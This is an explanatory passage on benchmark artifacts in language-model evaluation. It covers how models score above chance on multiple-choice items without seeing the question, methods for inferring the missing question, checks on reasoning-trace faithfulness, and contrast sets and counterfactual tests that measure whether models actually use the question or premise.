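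Web searches give some evidence about this wider kind of leakage. For their BenchMarker toolkit, Balepur and colleagues searched for items from 12 benchmarks and had GPT-5 judge whether the results contained them. They found 45% of the MMLU items and 38% of the ARC items online, but only 5% of the items in PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, and almost none of those in HellaSwag. Yet models did best without the question on PIQA and HellaSwag, where a majority vote of three models solved 88% and 84% of the items. Leaked web pages are therefore a poor explanation for the highest scores. However, the search missed many items that human annotators found online, and training data may include benchmark files that no search engine lists.

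### Judging each option alone

If models aren't just remembering letters, they must be using the content of the options. Some cues are within a single option. For instance, a model may have learned that options containing "not" are often wrong. Other cues depend on comparing the options, such as when only one of them contains two numbers.

To separate the two, *Artifacts or Abduction* showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false, so any success had to come from information within a single option. The worked examples contained about as many right answers as distractors, so they did not suggest that "False" was the usual reply.

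Four true-or-false judgements are not directly comparable with one choice among four, so the researchers converted them into a score for each item:

- 0.25 if the model marks no option true
- 0 if it marks at least one option true but not the correct one
- 1/k if it marks k options true, including the correct one

The model would then guess among the options it had marked true. In the slides, the model marks only "2, 3" as true for the finite-field item, which scores 1. If it had also marked "2", it would score 0.5, because it would have to guess between the two. Marking only "2" would score 0, and marking nothing would score 0.25.

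Under this rule, for any pattern of marks, the scores it would get if A, B, C or D were the right answer always add up to 1. Marks unrelated to the right answer therefore average 0.25, the same as random guessing on an ordinary four-option item. This makes it fair to compare the single-option score with choices-only accuracy.

Without the question, the models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged options one at a time than when they saw all four together. They did better than in either case when they judged single options with the question, so on these benchmarks the question helped more than seeing the other options. The researchers left Falcon out of this comparison because it did very badly on the true-or-false task, even with the question.

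The results on HellaSwag depended on the model. LLaMA-2 again did better when it saw all the options together, which helped it more than seeing the question with one option at a time. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better judging the options one at a time. A language model wrote HellaSwag's distractors, so a distractor can look machine-written by itself, and a model may not need the other options to reject it. The researchers add that Mixtral and Phi-2 may also have struggled with long prompts, because HellaSwag's options are long.

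Balepur and colleagues conclude from ARC and MMLU that cues in single options don't fully explain choices-only accuracy, and that models probably reason over the options as a group. The results suggest this but don't prove it, because the scoring rule discards information. Suppose a model gives "2, 3" a 45% probability of being true and gives each of the other options 20%. Because none of these exceeds 50%, the model marks nothing true and scores 0.25. Choosing the option with the highest probability would have given the right answer, using only probabilities the model assigned to each option separately. The models' default settings also added randomness to their replies. When LLaMA-2 always gave its most probable reply, its single-option score without the question rose on all three benchmarks. The higher score still didn't account for all of the choices-only accuracy, but part of the original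 gap came from the method.

Different benchmarks also seem to contain different kinds of cues. Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, an older and much less extensively pretrained model, on the options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag, well above LLaMA-2's prompted score, but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. They suggest that HellaSwag has many surface patterns that a model can learn from the training items, while success on ARC draws on world knowledge that larger models acquire in pretraining. T5's failure on ARC is only weak evidence for this explanation, but the explanation fits how models behave when asked to guess the missing question.

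### Guessing the missing question

Someone who sees the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum" can reasonably guess that the question was about renewable resources. *Artifacts or Abduction* tests whether models can do the same with a two-step prompt. In the first step, the model sees only the options and writes a question for them. In the second, it picks an answer to that question from the same options. The paper calls this abductive question inference, where abduction means looking for the explanation that best fits an observation.

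On ARC and MMLU, the two-step method was about as accurate as the plain choices-only prompt. On HellaSwag, it was more accurate for three of the four models. But the models could have ignored their inferred questions in the second step and answered from the options alone. To check this, the researchers replaced the inferred question with a randomly chosen one from the test set. Accuracy was lower with the random question in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so the models made some use of the questions they had written. The researchers acknowledge that part of the difference may come from random questions being misleading, but respond that the inferred questions usually fitted the options.

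Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the plain choices-only prompt works by inferring questions. If it did, the two methods should succeed on the same items. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa across models and benchmarks was 0.32, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each method were right half the time, the two would be both right or both wrong on 50% of the items by chance, and on 66% with a kappa of 0.32. Only one method would be right on the remaining 34%.

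The figure is hard to interpret. The models' replies were partly random, so the plain prompt would not agree perfectly with itself on a second run, and without measuring that agreement we can't tell how far 0.32 is below the maximum. On the other hand, both methods include the options, so they could agree because of the same surface cues. The results by benchmark give some support to this possibility. Kappa was lowest on MMLU, at 0.15 to 0.25, and highest on HellaSwag, at 0.33 to 0.46. T5 found strong surface patterns in HellaSwag, so the agreement there may have little to do with recovering the question.

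The inferred questions themselves give more direct evidence. The researchers read them for 50 ARC items on which LLaMA-2's two-step answer was right and 50 on which it was wrong. In the first group, 43 of the inferred questions could be answered by one of the options, and 18 of those 43 (42%) had the same meaning as the original question. In the second group, 41 were answerable and none had the same meaning as the original. LLaMA-2 usually answered its own questions correctly in both groups, so most failures came from writing a question that suited the wrong option.

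None of the 18 matches was word for word, which counts against the idea that LLaMA-2 was reciting the test. But the standard for a match was fairly loose, since two questions only had to test the same knowledge. One original question described logging companies that don't replant trees and asked how this might affect people who need boards. The inferred question asked what happens when demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low, and the researchers counted it as a match. Other matches were easy to guess. When all four options begin with "Penguins", the question probably asks for a fact about penguins. That example comes from Phi-2, which matched the original in only 18% of the corresponding cases, compared with 38% for both Falcon and Mixtral.

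A model can guess the question wrong and still choose the right option. For the finite-field item, the slides show the inferred equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, whose solutions are 2 and 3. This is school algebra and involves no finite field, but the answer is still C. Given four organ systems, Falcon generated a question about which one produces hormones. The original question was which one helps to keep body temperature normal, and the endocrine system is the answer to both. Guesses fail most visibly when the original question contains a negative. Given the options aluminum, copper, plastic and water, LLaMA-2 generated a question about the best conductor of electricity and chose copper, but the original question was which was least likely to let electricity flow.

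To measure how useful the inferred questions were, the researchers sampled another 100 from LLaMA-2 and had a person with access to Google answer them, which removes LLaMA-2's own mistakes from the result:

| Inferred question | Share of cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No option answers it | 15% | 0 |
| Answerable, same meaning as the original | 28% | 1.00 |
| Answerable, different meaning | 57% | 0.293 |

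The overall score is 0.28 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.293, or about 0.45, of which the matching questions contribute 0.28. The 0.293 comes from only 57 cases and is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, so it is weak evidence for Balepur and colleagues' interpretation that even mismatched questions tend to favour the right option. On this evidence, question inference helps mainly when the model recovers the original question, which LLaMA-2 did for a little over a quarter of the ARC items.

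### What models write when they reason

The two-step prompt makes a model infer a question whether or not it would have done so by itself. The reasoning that newer models write lets researchers look at which strategies they use without being told to. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues did this with 180 choices-only reasoning traces on ARC items, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B. One author sorted the traces into strategies. A second author independently labelled 20 of them and agreed 93% of the time. They found five strategies, and one trace can contain several:

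| Strategy | What the model does | Example from a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Looks for an option that is true in its own right | Needing energy to survive is a universal truth |
| Elimination | Discards options that are false | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Naming patterns | Points out properties that some options share | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guesses what the item asked and answers that | The item probably asks how to get reliable results |
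| Shallow cues | Uses a feature that requires no knowledge of the subject | 1.5 is the only value with a 5 in it |

Balepur and colleagues consider only the shallow cues a clear problem. In their view, the other four strategies use skills the item was meant to test, or more advanced ones, as a student with partial knowledge does when making an informed guess. They report that these four appear in the traces more often than shallow cues do.

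When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. The 83% is not directly comparable with LLaMA-2's 42%, because LLaMA-2 had to write a question for every item, whereas the newer models did so only when they chose to.

The gap between 83% and 9% is also weaker evidence than it seems. The right option is by definition the answer to the original question, so a model that recovers that question will nearly always succeed. But a model may also lean towards the right option for some other reason and then write a question to fit it, which makes it more likely to hit on the original than a model that leans towards a distractor. In the same paper's regression of success on the strategies used, trying to guess the question, whether or not the guess was right,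 had no detectable association with success on ARC.

Shallow cues were the exception in that regression, where their presence roughly halved the odds of a right answer on ARC. According to the paper's text, traces that don't support their own answer also predict failure, but the p-value is 0.067, above the paper's 5% threshold. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. The ARC result suggests that shallow cues are not the main source of choices-only success, though models may use them mostly on items where they find no better clue.

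Some traces are hard to classify because they mix knowledge with test-taking sense. In the item with oil, coal, trees and aluminum, the model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal, so looking for the odd one out could not decide between them. It chose trees on the grounds that questions about renewable resources are more common in education. In another trace, the options were four ways of plotting data. The model correctly described what each one is for, but that knowledge played little part in its choice. It chose the stem-and-leaf plot because it is the least common, and the researchers present the case as a flaw in the dataset.

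### Do the traces show how the model got its answer?

All of this assumes that the written reasoning is related to how the model reaches its answer. A model could choose an option because of a cue it never mentions and then write a plausible justification. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks for this.

The answers that models gave with and without reasoning agreed far more often than random choices would. If reasoning had completely changed the answers, we could learn nothing from the traces about how models answer directly. But a model can reach the same option in different ways, so the agreement doesn't establish that the trace describes how the model chooses without reasoning.

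GPT-5 used the traces to predict which option the model had chosen and was right more than 90% of the time. The traces therefore support the answers that follow them, but an invented justification would do so equally well. GPT-5 could not predict from the traces whether the chosen answer was correct.

The last check was an experiment on 42 ARC items that the three models had answered correctly from the options alone. For each item, the researchers duplicated the correct option, added a synonym of it, replaced it with nonsense or turned it into a false statement. A model would have failed the check if it had kept its answer without mentioning the change, but none ever did. With the options "a proton", "a neutron", "an electron" and "an electron", for example, one model remarked on the repetition, suggested that it might point to the intended answer, and chose the first "electron".

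This third check is the most informative, because the researchers knew what they had changed. But it covers only 42 items and some very conspicuous changes, such as the word "banana" among three scientific purposes. A model whose trace mentions "banana" may not mention a slight difference in style that affects its choice, and such a cue may be impossible to put into words. A model also passes if it changes its answer without explaining why. Balepur and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee the traces are faithful, and call them "soft evidence" about how models could succeed.

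A more convincing approach is to take the reason given in a trace, change the item so that the reason no longer applies, and see whether the answer changes. The paper does this once, with an item where Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked a car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model answered incorrectly. One case isn't enough to show how often this would work, but the method tests the cause of an answer instead of relying on the model's explanation of it.

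### Telling models which strategy to use

Researchers can also tell a model which strategy to use and compare the results, as the two-step prompt does. In *No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, the elimination prompt has a model eliminate distractors one by one, and the passage inference prompt has it invent a passage that would justify an option. Models were about as accurate with either prompt as with the plain choices-only prompt, so the paper concludes that their success reflects genuine reasoning and not just artifacts in the data.

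The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. Elimination and passage inference are different procedures, so similar accuracy doesn't show which of them, if either, the plain prompt resembles. Accuracy may instead be similar because the same cues in the options limit all three. A model can eliminate options because they sound wrong, or invent a passage for the option it already favours. Measuring item-by-item agreement, for example with Cohen's kappa, would be more useful, as would a control with someone else's passage.

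Reading comprehension also makes it harder to call such strategies legitimate. A model can use its knowledge of science, which a science item is supposed to test, without seeing the question. But a reading item is supposed to test whether the model can understand a particular passage, and a model that imagines the passage, however cleverly, hasn't read it.

### Is inferring the question a flaw in the test?

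Researchers disagree about what to call choices-only success. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown define exploitation as any accuracy above random guessing that a model gets by reasoning over the options alone. By this measure, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA were the most exploitable of their datasets, with every model scoring significantly above chance on all three. The definition applies whether the model guessed the question or spotted a stray number. A test item is meant to measure whether someone can answer its question, and a model that never saw the question hasn't shown that it can.

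Balepur and colleagues reply that choices-only accuracy alone doesn't show that either the dataset or the model is flawed. To choose trees in the resources item, a model has to know that trees are renewable and that oil, coal and aluminum are not, which is what the item was meant to test. A model that infers the question from the options and answers it correctly would presumably also have answered the original correctly, so its score on the item doesn't overstate what it knows.

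Much of the disagreement is about what the score should measure. If it should estimate what a model knows, it does little harm when the model correctly infers the question from the options. If it should show whether a model responds to the exact question asked, the item fails, because a model can find the answer without reading that question. Inferring the question can also distort a measure of knowledge. Choosing between trees and aluminum took a sense of which questions examiners like to ask, so a test-taker who knew just as much about natural resources but less about exams could have chosen aluminum. The finite-field item is a clearer case, because solving an ordinary quadratic equation shouldn't earn credit for finite-field algebra.

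The BenchMarker toolkit turns this distinction into a rule. Balepur and colleagues illustrate it with an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it could notice that the other three don't break down, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. Both routes lead to the same answer, so the toolkit also asks models to guess the question. It labels an item as having a shortcut if models find the right option without the question and their guesses don't match the original question.

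GPT-5 decides whether the questions match, which means testing the same concepts and not using the same words. It agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items. Labelling nothing as a shortcut would have agreed on 64%, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 84% of a smaller sample. The rule makes a large difference to the results:

| Benchmark | Chance | Solved from the options | Labelled as having a shortcut |
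|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 84% | 14% |
| ARC | 25% | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA | 33% | 52% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 51% | 21% |
| MMLU | 25% | 49% | 9% |
| AQuA | 20% | 22% | 20% |

On ARC, models solved more than half of the items from the options alone, but the rule finds a shortcut in only 6%. If that figure is right, people who treat choices-only accuracy as the share of faulty items have greatly exaggerated the problem. However, there are reasons to think the figure is too low, and others to think it is too high.

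The rule can miss shortcuts because the model answers first and guesses the question afterwards. A model might pick "soda can" because it is the only drink among the options, then work backwards from that answer to a question about recycling. The guess would match the real question, so the item would be classified as free of shortcuts. The two-step prompt would reduce this risk by asking for the question before the answer, though the model could already favour an option when it writes the question.

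The rule can also label items as having a shortcut when they don't, because it doesn't account for lucky guesses. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, the models solved 22% of the items without the question, about what random guessing would give. The rule still labels 20% of the items as having a shortcut, and in nearly all of these the model could have guessed the answer by luck and then guessed the question wrong. On PIQA, random guessing between the two options gets half the items right, so luck could explain many of the labels there too.

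Informed guesses are also hard to classify. One ARC item asks how a skin cell from a mouse is similar to an amoeba, and the right option is that both need energy. Phi-2 chose that option after inferring a different question, about the characteristics of eukaryotic cells. BenchMarker's rule counts this as a shortcut. But knowing that all cells need energy is knowledge of biology, and the study of reasoning traces lists recalling facts and eliminating false options among the less problematic strategies. The rule checks only whether a model recovered the question, so it can group answers based on knowledge with answers based on shallow cues.

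The label also depends on the model. With GPT-5 alone, the toolkit finds shortcuts in 31% of HellaSwag items, compared with 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The options are the same in all three cases, but the models differ in which items they solve and how well they guess the questions. The majority vote removes only some of this variation.

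## Does a model that can do without the question ignore it when it is there?

Suppose a model takes a 100-item test twice, once with the full prompt and once with only the options. It scores 80% with the questions and 45% without them. It is tempting to conclude that the options account for more than half of its full-prompt score. The item-by-item results show why that doesn't follow:

| | Right without the question | Wrong without the question | Total |
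|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the full prompt | 42 | 38 | 80 |
| Wrong with the full prompt | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

We can't tell from the totals alone how many items the model got right both with and without the question. The overlap is at most 45, because the model got only 45 right without the question. It is at least 25, because the model got 80 right with the question, and 80 + 45 is 25 more than the 100 items in the test. The model could therefore have solved anywhere from 35 to 55 items only when it had the question. The difference between the totals, 35, is the 38 items where the question helped minus the three where it hurt.

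The true overlap is 42, but this doesn't show that the options produced those 42 full-prompt answers. One model might pick the odd one out on all 42 items and never use the question, while another might work out all 42 answers from the question and give the same answers with completely different distractors. Both would produce the table above, so no calculation from the table can distinguish them. These answers are overdetermined, like C in the finite-field item, where the algebra and picking the odd one out lead to the same option.

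The table shows that the model doesn't always ignore the question. If it did, it would choose in the same way with or without the question, and random variation in its replies would help about as often as it hurt. Instead, adding the question turned 38 wrong answers into right ones and only three right answers into wrong ones. Part of that difference could still arise because a prompt with no question is strange. The table leaves open how the model answered the 42 items it got right both times and the 17 it got wrong both times.

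With the full prompt, the model is right on 42 of the 45 items that it can solve from the options alone (93%) and on 38 of the other 55 (69%). Balepur and colleagues report a similar gap in real models in their work on BenchMarker. We should expect such a gap even from a model that always uses the question, because the same knowledge can help with or without it. For example, a model that knows which resources are renewable has an advantage on the item about trees and coal whether or not it sees the question. The gap alone therefore does not show that a model relies only on the options when it has the full prompt.

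Researchers often treat a high choices-only score as grounds for doubting the full-prompt score. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 open models on six benchmarks and concluded that such scores raise serious concerns about whether good results reflect genuine knowledge. In their most striking case, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 89.2% on HellaSwag with the full prompt and 74.9% with only the options. By the same arithmetic as above, it got between 64.1% and 74.9% of the items right both times. The model needed the question for between 14.3% and 25.1% of the items, but it may have used it on many more.

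### Changing the question while keeping the options

To test whether a model uses the question, researchers can give it two questions with the same options but different right answers. A model that ignores the question has the same chance of picking each option both times. If it picks the first question's answer with probability p, it picks the second's with probability at most 1 − p, so it averages at most one right answer per pair. Its accuracy over many pairs can't exceed 50% except by luck, however much the options give away. Researchers call a collection of such pairs a contrast set.

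A cue in the options stays the same when the question changes, so it must point to a wrong answer for at least one of the two questions. This makes each pair a small conflict test. The score also puts an upper limit on how often the model ignores the question. If it ignores the question in a share r of the pairs, its accuracy is at most 1 − r/2, even if it answers everything else correctly. A score of 90% therefore means that it ignores the question in no more than 20% of the pairs. A low score is harder to interpret, because the questions may be too difficult.

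Srikanth and Rudinger ran an early test on natural language inference, where the premise takes the place of the question. They trained one RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses in SNLI, which scored 70%, and another on both sentences, which scored 91%. They then looked for examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, since these were the most likely to contain giveaways. One author rewrote the premise to change the right label, and the other independently labelled the edited examples as a check. In one example, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is now true.

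Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 such edits to SNLI and 300 to a related dataset, in which the model judges whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The model with the full input scored between 75% and 90% on seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% on edits that turned a neutral example into an entailment. A word-counting model with the full input scored 16% on the SNLI edits and 24.3% on the others, both far below chance. These low scores result partly from how the researchers chose the examples, but they also confirm that the edits contained no easy verbal clue to the new label.

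RoBERTa used the premise most of the time, so it relied on the hypothesis much less than the hypothesis-only version's 70% score suggests. But it averaged 73% on the SNLI edits, compared with 91% on ordinary test examples. The edited examples may be harder, or the old cues may still have misled it in some cases. For a small group of examples from the second dataset, the model remained highly confident in the old label after the edit, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong cues. They write in their title that such models can ignore context "but they don't", but they conclude more carefully that models overcome the cues in many cases, though not all.

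### Swapping in a random premise

Random swaps avoid the work of writing 600 edits by hand. The counterfactual attentiveness test of Elazar and colleagues starts from examples where the model predicts some relation between the two sentences, such as entailment. After the swap, the sentences are almost certainly unrelated, so the right label becomes "neutral". Attentiveness is the percentage of predictions that change, averaged over five swaps per example.

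The method works only if random pairs are unrelated. The researchers checked 50 pairs from each of their ten datasets by hand and found that the label should change in 92% to 100% of cases. They left out SNLI, where this held for only 70%. Its premises are image captions, which often mention men, women and children, so a random premise can easily contradict the hypothesis.

Attentiveness depended heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small inference dataset, trained models changed their predictions at least 97% of the time when the premise became irrelevant. On the much larger MNLI, they did so between 46.9% and 81.8% of the time, depending on the model.

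The strength of the cues in a dataset did not predict how attentive its models were. On MNLI, models trained on the hypothesis alone beat the majority baseline by roughly 20 to 30 points. On three reading comprehension datasets, models trained on part of the input beat it by 32 to 71 points, yet models with the full input had attentiveness above 95%. Weak cues predicted attentiveness better, since nearly all the full-input models were attentive when a partial-input baseline beat the majority baseline by less than ten points.

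Worked examples in the prompt sometimes made a model less sensitive to its input. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MNLI predictions with no worked examples but only 62.0% with nine, although its accuracy on the normal test improved. The researchers suggest that it may have memorised parts of the dataset. The examples may also have taught it cues in the dataset that give away the answer. In either case, a benchmark score would show only the improvement in accuracy.

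Training T5-large on the randomly paired sentences, labeled "neutral", raised its attentiveness on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. When the researchers added such pairs to GPT-3's worked examples, attentiveness rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%.

A high attentiveness score doesn't show that a model understands the task. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could score nearly perfectly by checking whether the two texts share words, because randomly paired texts seldom do.

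Their method is also hard to apply to multiple-choice tests. A four-option item has no equivalent of the "neutral" label, and if the tester swaps in a random question, probably none of the options will answer it. A model that then picks the odd one out may do so only because no option is correct. A fair test needs a second question that one of the other options answers.

### A contrast set from existing items

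*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends contrast sets for finding shortcuts in multiple-choice tests, but adds that people usually have to write them by hand. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) found a way to build one from existing items. Suppose two items both include the options "the sun" and "the rain", and "the sun" is the right answer to one and "the rain" to the other. Each answer is then a plausible distractor for the other question, so both questions can use the same two options and have different right answers.

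The researchers searched 7,611 items from six science and commonsense datasets for such pairs. They linked two items if the right answer to each closely matched a distractor in the other. A language model trained on inference data judged how similar the options were. The threshold was strict, but "rain" could still match "rainfall". An algorithm then selected as many linked pairs as possible without using any item twice. This gave 410 pairs, or 820 two-option questions, without anyone writing a new question.

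Three doctoral students compared 50 of these questions with versions that had a randomly chosen distractor, and all three found the mined distractors significantly more plausible. In one question about the most diverse and abundant organisms on Earth, the right answer was "prokaryotic cells", the mined distractor was "coelenterates" (a group of animals), and the random distractor was "mild heating process".

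Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 models from the LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi families. On the original items, many beat random guessing without the question, and models with higher full-prompt scores tended to have higher choices-only scores. The researchers then ranked the models by full-prompt accuracy on the original items and on the contrast set. A model that relied on the options much more than the other models did would rank lower on the contrast set than on the original items.

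They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of models and counts how often the two rankings agree on which is better:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the rankings disagreed on about four pairs with five examples and about three with ten. No model fell far, and Balepur and Rudinger concluded that none of the 12 was a "choices-only cheater".

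This is good evidence that differences in reliance on the options don't explain the rankings. It is much weaker evidence about how much the models rely on the options, because reliance that all the models share may not change their ranks. If every model answered a fifth of the original items from the options alone, all of them could lose accuracy on the contrast set and keep the same order. Accuracy on the pairs would be more informative than rank, since it sets an upper limit on the share of pairs in which a model can be ignoring the question.

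The construction also removes some cues that models might rely on. Both options in a pair were right answers in their original items, so neither should look like a typical distractor. If a model usually picks the option that looks most like a right answer, that rule would help little here, and the model might use the question instead. So it could do well on the contrast set and still rely on the cue in ordinary items. A stricter conflict test would keep a strong cue and make it point to the wrong option.

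The 820 questions also include few from the datasets with the strongest cues. Later models did best from the options alone on PIQA and HellaSwag, but PIQA provided only four of the questions, despite providing 1,838 of the original items, and HellaSwag was not among the six datasets. About 81% of the questions came from CommonsenseQA and QASC. The questions also have only two options, while the original items had up to eight. To check whether this mattered, the researchers tested the models on the same questions with their original options, and the rankings were again very similar.

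### Related tests on models from 2025 and 2026

All 12 of those models are now old, but Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran a conflict test on newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They changed an image instead of the wording of the question. They took 40 items from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and replaced each image with one that matched a distractor, which made that distractor the right answer. The text and the options stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5 and from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

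Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned associations between images and answers, but the results also show that the models used the new images. If GPT-5 had ignored the image, it would have kept its original answers, and the 83.3% that had been right would have become wrong. Its score could then have been at most 16.7%, even if all its earlier mistakes happened to match the new images. It actually scored 35 points higher. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a maximum of 19.2%, about 28 points below its actual score.

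We can't tell how many of the remaining errors were due to the old answer, because accuracy alone doesn't show which wrong options the models chose. The researchers also acknowledge that some new images may have been harder to interpret. With 40 items, the test gives only a rough idea of how sensitive the models are to the image.

In another experiment, the same researchers found that a model can use the options very differently when it has all the information. They used 175 items that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer properly without the image. The text often asked for little more than the diagnosis, so without the image the model had almost nothing except the options. When the researchers replaced all four distractors with irrelevant options from other items, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is chance, but its accuracy with the image rose from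 66.3% to 90.9%.

The original distractors therefore helped GPT-5 when it had to guess but hindered it when it could see the image. If it had chosen its answers the same way in both conditions, the two scores should have moved in the same direction. GPT-5 may still have used the options when it had the image, because irrelevant distractors are easy to rule out, and that benefit could hide the loss of a useful cue.

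*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* includes a similar experiment with harder distractors. For 197 of its legal items, the researchers replaced the distractors with the right answers to other items from the same area of law, matched for type and length. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, significantly below the 25% expected by chance. The cues it used now led it away from the right option, so this is a conflict test even though the question stayed the same. Its full-prompt accuracy fell much less, from 79.2% to 74.6%.

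We can use these figures to make a rough estimate of reliance. Suppose that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers a share r of the items as if it had no question, and that the new distractors don't affect its other answers. Its full-prompt accuracy should then fall by r times the 21.8-point drop in choices-only accuracy. The observed drop was 4.6 points, which gives r = 4.6/21.8, or about 21%. This estimate is very uncertain. The 4.6-point drop amounts to only nine items, so the true share could well be zero. It could also be higher than 21% if the new distractors were easier to rule out with the question visible.

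Small drops like this one are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model changes its answers for no good reason. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) controls for this in its tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models. The tests use prompts with a misleading cue that points to a wrong option. The researchers also run a version of each item with neutral filler text and count how often the model switches to that same wrong option on items it first got right. This rate is the "switching floor", and only switching above it counts as an effect of the cue. Tests that edit the question or the distractors need a similar baseline.

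Balepur and colleagues' study of reasoning traces provides some further evidence. They also gave three models the full prompt, including the question, for the items whose choices-only traces they had analysed. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and named patterns, but they never tried to guess the question. They did mention shallow cues, but usually after solving the item. In a problem about a turtle's speed, for instance, a model remarked that some of the speeds were too fast to be plausible. This suggests that the models used such cues as a check and not as their main method, though these traces are no more certain to be faithful than the choices-only ones.

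### Cues that need both parts

A choices-only score near chance can also mislead people, because a cue may appear only when a model combines the question with the options. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two words together gave away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
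|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so knowing only that the hypothesis contains B leaves all three labels equally likely. The same is true of any code word in the premise. In the most extreme version, the nine combinations make up the entire dataset. No model can then beat chance from the premise or the hypothesis alone, but a model given both can get everything right by memorising the nine combinations, without understanding any of the sentences.

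They found a milder version of the problem in the real dataset. A BERT model that received only the hypothesis scored 70.10% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, so one extra word solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. In one example, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the extra word was "camera". People near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data, so the model correctly predicted a contradiction, although the word "camera" alone doesn't justify that answer.

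Something similar could happen in a multiple-choice benchmark if the right option tended to repeat an unusual word from the question. A model given the full prompt could score well by matching words, but its choices-only accuracy could be exactly at chance because it couldn't tell which word was repeated without seeing the question.

A contrast set wouldn't necessarily reveal this shortcut. If each of the two questions shares a word with its own right answer, a word-matching model changes its answer when the question changes and gets both items right. A good score therefore shows that the model uses the question, but perhaps only superficially. To detect word matching, testers would need items in which a distractor repeats a word from the question.

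### Dependence on a cue without following it

*Auditing Failure Attribution*, from October 2026, tests separately whether a cue exists and whether a model uses it. In the task, a language model called a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and identifies the step that caused the failure. "Attribution" here means blaming a step, not dividing credit for an answer between parts of the input. A good judge should compare steps, for example by noticing that an agent claims to have a book it never found.

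One test compares a judge with a simple classifier that sees only part of the log. The researchers count the judge's gains (cases it gets right and the classifier gets wrong) and its losses (the reverse). The judge's accuracy minus the classifier's always equals gains minus losses, as in the 100-item example, where the 35-point difference is 38 minus 3.

On a set of 163 failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only one step at a time were each right 82 times, but often on different failures. They were both right on only 36, slightly fewer than the 41 expected if their successes were unrelated. GPT-4.1 missed 46 failures that the classifier got right. It was also right on 46 of the failures that the classifier missed, or 57% of them, so it must have used something that the classifier did not, which the totals alone would not show.

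Gains and losses don't show why a judge got the shared cases right, so the researchers also moved a cue to see whether the answers moved with it. They used 311 logs from a system called ALFAgent, into which the benchmark's makers had inserted errors. The way the makers did this accidentally cut off the agent's written reasoning right after the faulty step in 310 of the logs, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. The researchers then added plausible reasoning to all the later steps, which moved the cue to the end of the log and left the error where it was.

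GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, seemed to make little use of the cue. Their original accuracy was below 60%, although following the cue would have got nearly every answer right. After the change, their accuracy fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points, respectively. None of the 361 correct answers they had given at the old stopping point moved to the new one.

The researchers also trained two small Qwen models on the benchmark's labels, twice each. All four trained judges scored at least 99.7% on the original logs. When the cue moved, the smaller model's two runs lost 97.7 and 99.0 points, and the larger model's lost 35.7 and 30.9. The added text explains little of this drop, because it lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points before training and lowered the score of a classifier that couldn't see the cue by 9.0 points. The trained judges had learned to depend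 on where the reasoning stopped.

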